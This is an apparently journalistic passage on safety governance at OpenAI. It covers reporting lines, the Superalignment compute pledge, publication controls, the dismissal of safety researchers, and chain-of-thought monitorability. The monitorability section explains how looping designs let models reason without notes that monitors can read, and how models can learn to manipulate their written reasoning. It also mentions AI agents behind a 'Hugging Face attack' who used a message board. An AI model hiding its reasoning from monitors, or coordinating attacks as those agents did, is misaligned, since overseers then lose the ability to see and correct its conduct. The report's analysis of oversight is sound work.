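Brockman gained more from these changes than anyone else. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI formally put him in charge of product strategy, on top of his work on computing infrastructure, according to Mint's *OpenAI gives Greg Brockman more control in massive shake-up*. After Simo resigned, CNBC called him the company's new second-in-command. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, published in November, reports that he phoned Dresser in August, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. In a public post that month, he praised her for leading the revenue organisation "through a formative period". Outsiders could not have known from the post that he had given her the news of her removal, and announcements about departing safety leaders may leave out just as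 much.

Chen's authority extends to what researchers may ask the company's own models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, citing The Information, reports that he told staff to stop asking the models certain cryptography questions, in case a discovery broke the encryption that protects the internet. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI has not published a full organisation chart, so the table relies on press reports and the April 2025 text of the *Preparedness Framework*, which may have changed since. Altman, as chief executive, has authority over everyone named in the table.

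| Power | Holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Product strategy and computing infrastructure | Brockman | Mint and PYMNTS |
| Removing senior commercial staff | Brockman, in at least one case | The Information |
| Limits on what researchers may ask models | Chen | The Free Press Journal, unconfirmed |
| Reporting line of the safety teams | Glaese, who reports to Chen | The Next Web and aidatumpoint |
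| Tests for catastrophic risks | Jain, who reports to Glaese | Constantin and PYMNTS |
| Recommending safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | *Preparedness Framework* |
| Accepting or rejecting those recommendations | OpenAI's leadership | *Preparedness Framework* |
| Overseeing these decisions | Safety and Security Committee of the board | *Preparedness Framework* |

Jain is the most senior manager in the table whose job is only safety. Glaese and Chen are both between her and Altman in the reporting line, and both are also responsible for delivering research.

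Some research leaders also favour caution, so disputes over pace do not simply set them against safety staff. In November 2026 Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and found both researchers and executives divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly argued that month for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Chen's instruction on cryptography was also a cautious use of his power.

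Executives can also use a reorganisation to strengthen protective work. Brockman said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security around August, after the Hugging Face incident, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The move did not necessarily give more people the authority to object to a launch, since an engineer who repairs a network may have no say in which models run on it.

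### A comparison with Google

Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. The Brain team, based mostly in California, and London's DeepMind became Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining their staff and computing power would speed up progress, so safety was not the main reason for the merger. In April 2024 Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into the merged lab, telling employees that this would bring them closer to where the company built its models. Chen gave almost the same reason at OpenAI two years later.

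Pichai moved other responsibility teams to Google's central trust and safety department, outside the company's main AI laboratory. OpenAI, by contrast, put its safety teams inside its research organisation in July 2026. Google's arrangement gives its central staff more distance from the people who train the models, but it is hard to tell whether they can delay a launch, because Google publishes little about launches its reviewers have delayed.

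### Integration or independence

Chen's case for integration is mainly about timing. He wants safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Much of a model's behaviour depends on choices researchers make long before the final tests, such as which examples it learns from, what training rewards and which tools it can use. A safety team that first sees a model at the end may have to either approve it or ask the company to throw away months of work. If the team works with the model's designers from the start, it can raise the same concern when a fix takes an afternoon.

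Safety researchers also depend on the research organisation for unreleased models, training code, compute and colleagues who can explain an odd result. A separate department would have to request all of these and could spend much of its time waiting. These delays matter more when release cycles are faster. If a review takes three weeks and a new version appears every two, people will look for ways around it.

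Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack partly support Chen's case, because the leaders who handled the outage might have learned of the agents' message board if teams had been in closer contact. These events all happened before Glaese's appointment, or at most within days of it, so they are not evidence against the new structure. Poor communication does less to explain the advice of 27 June to let the run continue. The responders who gave it knew about the board, so more meetings would have made a difference only if someone in them had been willing to argue.

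The case for independent safety teams starts with evaluators' incentives. The Next Web cites critics, in general terms, who say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. A manager who needs a launch to succeed also decides, or at least influences, the evaluator's pay and promotion. Even if he never threatens her, she can see that colleagues who solve problems get better assignments than those who keep finding them. Over time she may come to interpret ambiguous results the way her manager would, without feeling that she gave in.

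Independence also forces disagreements up to senior leaders. In the example of the late evaluation, the two managers had separate bosses and had to take their argument upwards, where a chief executive or a board would hear of it. This causes delay and some bad feeling. An independent reviewer may also know too little about the model to ask good questions, and engineers quickly learn what to write to satisfy a reviewer who can't check their report.

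Safety staff with a separate reporting line could still have a personal financial interest in a launch. At OpenAI they can hold equity, like their colleagues in product teams, and a successful model may make their shares more valuable. Fully independent judgement would also require changing how they are paid.

Much of this dispute comes from treating safety work as a single job, when it includes both helping to design safer models and judging whether they are safe enough. People doing the design work need to work closely with a model's other designers, but whoever judges its safety shouldn't depend for promotion on the person who wants it released. A company can integrate the design work and still give the final judgement to someone outside research. OpenAI's July reorganisation appears to have moved both kinds of work under Chen, so the strongest objections to it are about who judges safety.

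### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated companies have a standard way of dividing the work of managing risk, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who run the business, who are responsible for the risks they take. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, monitor the managers and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing what they claim and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

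Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Researchers and product teams in the first line would be responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk specialists in the second would support and challenge them, and auditors in the third would check the whole arrangement for gaps. At OpenAI, the first line would roughly be Chen's researchers and Brockman's product staff, and the second would be Jain's evaluators.

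The model may still allow OpenAI's arrangement, in which Jain's evaluators report through Chen. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body that promotes the model, lets companies blend the work of managers and risk specialists. In its 2020 revision, it required independence from management only for internal audit. A company that merges safety with research could therefore follow the model, provided that auditors outside the merged organisation examine it and report their findings to the board.

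*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for auditors who report directly to the board. A board usually learns about risk from the executives it supervises, who may be too optimistic or may not know what is happening several levels below them. Auditors could tell the board which safety practices work and which aren't followed. They could also take reports from employees who don't trust their managers. OpenAI's directors had no such auditors in 2023, when they relied on screenshots from Murati, one of the executives they were supposed to supervise.

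In the Hugging Face case, an auditor could have picked an alert from May, asked who had received it and what they did next, and discovered that it never reached the people who approved further tests. This requires patience and access to records more than deep knowledge of AI, so this kind of independent check is fairly easy to arrange.

Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. This last problem could be serious at an AI company, where an auditor can confirm that evaluators ran every test on their list without knowing whether it was the right list. Audits may also come too late, since a plan drawn up in January can miss a model that didn't exist until June.

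Banking's own experience with the three lines of defence suggests that the right organisational structure is not enough. Many British banks used the model before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

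### Evidence from banks and NASA

Researchers can measure status, at least crudely. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied a little over seventy large, publicly listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and how often the committee met.

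They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. They mainly measured this by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Across the whole period, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

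This is better evidence than anything available on AI companies, but it doesn't prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board might both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Measuring the index a year before the losses helps to rule out banks that promoted their risk officers in response to those losses, but a board could still have become more cautious, promoted its risk officer and then avoided dangerous loans.

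The index also measures rank and pay more than reporting lines. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The problem of cautious boards applies to this finding too, and the study measured profitability rather than harm to outsiders. A bank that makes a bad loan usually bears much of the loss itself, but many of the people harmed by a dangerous AI model might have no connection to the company that built it.

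OpenAI's reorganisation looks mixed by these standards. Glaese represents safety at a higher rank than a head of safety systems would, which should help if the bank results carry over. But she also runs research. A bank wouldn't ordinarily put its chief risk officer in charge of the trading desk too, and none of this evidence supports combining the two roles.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can go wrong when safety staff attend every meeting but depend on the programme they are checking. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing to assess the damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

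The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its main report in August 2003, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove it was safe. Safety staff took part in the discussions but were passive and did not act as a channel for dissent. The board also found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened them as independent advisers.

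NASA already had a central safety office, created after the Challenger disaster of 1986. An earlier commission had recommended an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia board found that the office lacked that authority and that safety work around the agency still relied on other programmes and centres for money. An outsider looking at the organisation chart in 2002 might well have missed these weaknesses.

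The board recommended creating an independent technical authority, which went further than moving a team. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board did not want every engineer who cared about safety to leave the programme. The people who asked for the images knew enough to worry because they worked closely on the shuttle, but everyone with the power to act on their worry also had a schedule to protect.

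One accident can't show how often an independent authority would prevent another, and investigators who know the outcome tend to notice the warnings that mattered. Shuttle engineers also had decades-old written requirements. AI evaluators still disagree about what many of their tests measure, so an independent authority at an AI company would have fewer settled standards to enforce and would need more advice from the researchers it was checking.

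The board's distinction is still useful for OpenAI, where the same leaders set the launch schedule and decide whether to require a recommended safeguard. This was already true when Heidecke ran a separate safety group. Reversing the July merger would give evaluators a different manager but leave the decision about safeguards with the same leaders.

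## Compute, research priorities and permission to publish

Executives can keep a safety team from doing its work without changing its name, staff or manager. They can deny it compute, or refuse it permission to study a question or publish what it finds. They don't have to announce these refusals, so outsiders usually learn of them from former employees.

### The compute pledge to Superalignment

OpenAI made its best-known promise of compute on 5 July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike, the team's co-leader, said "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

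The wording gave OpenAI a lot of flexibility. The 20% applied only to compute "secured to date", which excluded anything the company bought after July 2023. OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem instead of a team. It called Superalignment its main research bet but expected "many teams" to contribute, and it could arguably have counted the compute they used towards the 20%.

The pledge also didn't say how much compute was due each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever settled this. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth.

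An invented example shows how much the reading matters. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled that total every year. The last three columns show the share of each year's total that would go to alignment.

| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
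| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.75% |

Even on the most generous reading, the share falls from 20% to 2.5% without anyone breaking the promise. Twenty units would still be enough to run the same calculations in the fourth year as in the first. But alignment researchers want to study the newest models, and if those need more compute, twenty units will allow fewer experiments.

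About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, under any interpretation of that figure. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. These people said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team of about 25 did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one person said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

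Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been members of a team that had just lost its fight for resources. Leike publicly supported their account when he resigned, saying the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's article gives no figure for the compute the team received, so it supports the claim of a large shortfall but doesn't establish its size.

Five of the sources said the trouble got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start, and both accounts could be right. Several said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and that he had no part in the team's work after the crisis. If so, the pledge depended heavily on the standing of one founder, who lost it when he voted to dismiss Altman.

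A lab's leaders can also refuse a team compute because they honestly disagree with it about research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Altman and Brockman responded to his resignation by stressing rigorous testing and what the company could learn from the models it was building. Someone who thought testing current models was the best route to safety could reasonably have given less compute to a team working on the control of future ones. But OpenAI had advertised its compute pledge to recruit researchers, so leaders who held that view should have changed the pledge openly.

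Neither OpenAI nor its main rivals appear to have published an independently measured figure for the share of compute or staff devoted to safety research in 2025 or 2026. In its statement of 9 October 2026, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said it continued to "invest significant resources" in one branch of this research but gave no amount. To make a promise that outsiders could check, a lab would need to specify a share of its current compute, define which work counts and let someone outside the research leadership measure it.

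### Reading a model's reasoning

This branch of research studies chain-of-thought monitorability, the degree to which a model's written reasoning lets people see what it is doing and why. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" that work through a problem in writing before they answer. A person can read this writing, called the chain of thought, but when thousands of agents are running at once, another AI model has to do most of the reading. OpenAI's paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and answers. Much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack came from the agents' chains of thought.

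In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explains why a model's reasoning might be honest. If training rewards the model for good results and leaves its reasoning alone, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. If trainers also penalised bad thoughts, it might learn to stop writing them down. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning. The company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from customers mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up and, to a lesser extent, to stop competitors using it to train their own models.

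A model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning, because the model also computes between one written word and the next. To write each token (a word or part of a word), it passes information through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred. In a design called recurrent depth, or looping, a later layer sends information back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers several times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers would have to write notes along the way, which someone might read. If it could loop through those layers ten times, it could finish the plan without writing any notes.

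Looping also has commercial appeal. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model that runs 100 layers twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory and therefore costing less to operate.

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He argued that OpenAI had used little enough of it that the model still wrote down much of its reasoning.

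Astral Codex Ten finds some merit in this. Developers have added layers to their models for years without much protest, and reusing a layer hides no more reasoning than adding a new one. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4 had, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. When Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post.

A model's depth is also only a rough guide to how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document describing the model's tests and risks, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI's standard tests examined how much evidence of misbehaviour appeared in the model's reasoning, and that Astra's reasoning contained less than earlier models' did. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing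 a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next-best model. If that model completed one task in five, Astra would complete about two in three.

### Who may rule out a design

A company's research leaders decide whether to use a promising design that hides more of a model's reasoning. They choose the design before a large training run begins, and evaluators often measure its effects after the model exists. OpenAI's published arrangements do not appear to give its safety staff a vote on architecture.

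Several people in this dispute, including Pachocki and Chen, co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers could follow that advice and still use a design that reduces monitorability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice goes a little further by turning the paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A filing informs the regulator about a loss of monitorability but does not by itself prevent it.

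In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people seeing a model's scratchpad. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He could therefore get a hearing near the top of the company, but he could not force a decision.

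After OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, the three argued in their open letter for a stricter rule. The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and others, August 2026 | Designs that stop people seeing the scratchpad | Developers, by agreement |
| Pachocki's essay, September 2026 | Further development that fails shared safety standards | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies, as enforcers |
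| The dismissed researchers' letter, October 2026 | Anything that further reduces monitorability, for as long as companies rely on it for safety | OpenAI and the other frontier developers |
| Pachocki's post, November 2026 | Models beyond a common technical limit, until monitoring improves | Developers, by agreement |

In its reply to the letter, OpenAI said that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". A research leader also told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. thezvi notes that OpenAI would have expressed support whether it meant it or not. The reply also omits the letter's hardest request, that companies stop reducing monitorability while they still depend on it. OpenAI has said that it will keep investing in monitorability research and join a common commitment, but it has not named a design it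 will give up or a minimum level of monitorability it will maintain.

There is a reasonable case for waiting for a common commitment. A company that gave up a cheaper design alone might lose customers to a competitor that used it, and the less monitorable models would spread anyway. But every company can make that argument, and if they all do, nobody goes first. Hashim reports that some critics oppose even a small step because they want a norm that no developer trades monitorability for performance. Pachocki has warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. If OpenAI has already released a model with the technique, it is in an awkward position to ask others to hold back.

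It is unclear how much capability developers would lose by holding back on looping. Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's Fable model to compare two ways of doubling a model's layers. Fable estimated a gain of about 0.03 of a model generation from looping and about 0.25 from adding real layers, where a generation is a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, developers would lose little capability by giving up a little looping.

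Astral Codex Ten also argues that developers cannot yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, because models learn much of their reasoning from human text. If developers overcome that obstacle, company policy may be the main thing that keeps models reasoning in writing.

A ban on looping would not be enough on its own. Pachocki's essay lists other reasons monitoring is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

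OpenAI's researchers tested several of these influences in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026). Their two indirect measures were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. Some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did lower perplexity (better prediction of the next piece of text). Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

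That finding makes the governance question much larger, because developers have always tried to improve prediction, and protecting monitorability might require them to limit ordinary progress as well as unusual designs. Pachocki accepted this in November, when he called for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki's proposal is in principle broader than Balesni's, but he gave no initial limit or starting date.

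Pachocki is hopeful that researchers can improve the chain of thought as a monitoring tool, and wants to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and sees no promising backup plan at present. If the paper is right, a research leader who approves a less readable design is giving up a safeguard that the company cannot yet replace. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI companies should not gain capabilities at the expense of scrutiny. People outside the company also have a stake in that choice, because agents that nobody can monitor may harm them. But none of the proposals would give even a company's own safety staff a veto.

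### Permission to publish

AI companies usually control what their safety researchers publish, so researchers who lose an internal argument may be unable to make their evidence public. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its review of papers stricter. Current and former researchers said the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One employee said the company had stopped work that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competitors' models. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to do so.

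A six-month delay has a commercial purpose, since competitors can learn from a paper a method that took years to develop. Review can also limit misuse. A paper describing how to break a model's safeguards could help attackers, so researchers commonly give the affected company time to fix a flaw before they publish. Neither reason justifies blocking a finding merely because it makes a product look bad. But the same reviewers may weigh competition, misuse and the company's image, and an author whose paper is refused may not know which one decided it.

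Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that a company putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work. These answers explain a change of emphasis, but they don't settle whether OpenAI held back particular results because they were unwelcome.

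The Information reported in October 2025 that new rules at Meta required an extra review before researchers at FAIR, its long-established research laboratory, could publish. The change angered some of them, because FAIR had attracted scientists partly by letting them publish freely. A company competing to sell AI products has an obvious reason to check papers for trade secrets, but the extra review also gives managers another chance to stop a paper for other reasons.

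Two OpenAI publications are good evidence that the company doesn't suppress all bad news about monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with scoring code, so outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. The study of 10 November predicts that one of OpenAI's main safety tools will get weaker, and it lists Korbak as an author although the company had dismissed him about a month before.

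Developers can publish a general trend more easily than the details of a particular model. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and it affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. At OpenAI, Glaese wanted to ensure that outside investigators could not see the company's intellectual property.

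Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his August proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared. In their letter, the dismissed researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Even under clear rules, a researcher might be free to warn that some designs are dangerous but not to say that the company is using one.

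## Dismissals, staff protest and whistleblower protection

Researchers who lose an argument inside an AI company and cannot publish their evidence can keep objecting to managers and directors, resign, speak to the public or a regulator, or persuade colleagues to join them. Their employer can make each of these harder or riskier, often without breaking any law.

Objecting inside the company is the least risky option, at least at first. But managers control an objector's pay, projects and promotion, and once she has an official warning on file, her next complaint is riskier. Resigning is fairly easy for people whom competitors want to hire, especially in California, where the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. In Britain, Business Insider reported in April 2025, Google DeepMind held some staff to such agreements for up to a year. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity,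 which employees earn, or "vest", over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. Speaking publicly can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit over confidentiality. Joint action spreads these risks, but somebody has to organise it, often on the company's own messaging system.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that internal complaints then lose force. If a lab loses its most worried safety researchers, its managers may hear fewer objections. A threat to leave, however, can strengthen a complaint, because managers have a reason to listen to people they want to keep.

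### Exit agreements and the dismissals of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees' vested equity. Vox reported that month that they risked losing it if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign when he resigned that spring.

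OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the practice and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

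OpenAI did not have to cancel anyone's equity for the threat to work, because people who stayed silent gave it no reason to. The secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had previously worked on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarises a report by The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had lost a power struggle with Altman five months earlier. According to Silicon UK, OpenAI had held an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

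Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board. He said HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sending the board the memo.

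Officially, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier, which it treated as a leak. He considered the document benign, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. By his account, the company told him that without the security memo he would have received another warning and kept his job. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

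If Aschenbrenner is right, managers fired him partly for informing the board, which was responsible for supervising them. That would be worse than an ordinary confidentiality dispute, because staff who cannot safely write to the board have little reason to trust any internal channel. But nobody has published the warning, the memo or the shared document, and Aschenbrenner is the only source for the most incriminating remark.

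### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang also began with a leak inquiry. Within weeks of The Information's report on Astra's design, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was looking for the source, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted. Security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

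Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages exchanged with him on the encrypted app Signal. Greenblatt had drafted the proposal that Balesni was promoting inside OpenAI that summer, which opposed opaque designs. METR had also hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, which made him one of Korbak's working contacts. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

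The company gave each of them a somewhat different reason. Korbak said it told him he had broken trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He had used both OpenAI's Slack workspace and Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni said the company faulted him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both men said OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

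OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied on X that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked them to nearly a year earlier. By her account, her phone showed the executive's messages mixed with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She said she told the executive immediately, did not share the contents and asked IT again to remove her access, according to Financial Express.

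The three fired researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They posted it publicly on Thursday 8 October, according to CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had worked with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted by Engadget in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They also asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning its promise to embed outside evaluators.

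OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also alleged a further breach of trust but, as Associated Press (2026) noted, gave no specifics. They said they had supported the researchers' work and were "deeply sad" about the outcome. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

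| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | All three deny it, and so does Greenblatt | Investigated it, but did not mention it in the reply of 9 October | Who the source was |
| Contact with outside evaluators | Korbak says it was his job; Balesni says he had permission and removed secrets | Says they broke clear policies | What the policies said at the time, and what the two men shared |
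| Disappearing Signal messages | Korbak calls them basic security practice | Says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason | What the deleted messages contained |
| The executive's email | Wang says she opened one message by mistake and reported it | Says the access itself was not a problem | What it did object to |
| Motive | Balesni blames their putting safety before the company's near-term interests | Says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns | Who made the decision, and what they considered |

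The researchers' account is much more detailed, and other people could check much of it. IT staff would have a record of Wang's requests, the executive would know whether she reported the email, and OpenAI could confirm whether anyone there authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt. People who expect the records to contradict them usually avoid such specific claims. OpenAI says the account leaves something out, which is possible even if everything in it is true.

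OpenAI's account of Wang's case is the hardest to follow. In its first statement, the company accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" information. By 9 October it had dropped the word "accessing", and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access was not the problem. Investigators may have thought Wang had used something she read in the inbox, which she denies, but the company has not said so.

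People who handle secrets have good reason to use encrypted messages that delete themselves. In a leak inquiry, though, the missing messages look like destroyed evidence, and an innocent person cannot use them to clear their name. Greenblatt's two roles make this worse. He could properly discuss the attack logs with Korbak, but a conversation about the design of an unreleased model might have been off limits. Without the messages, it is difficult for either side to prove which conversation took place.

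There are at least three plausible explanations. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing secrets or risking a lawsuit. It may have used the inquiry to get rid of three critics. Or frightened managers may have punished ordinary behaviour that nobody had clearly banned. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI had reason to be nervous, because weeks earlier police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal.

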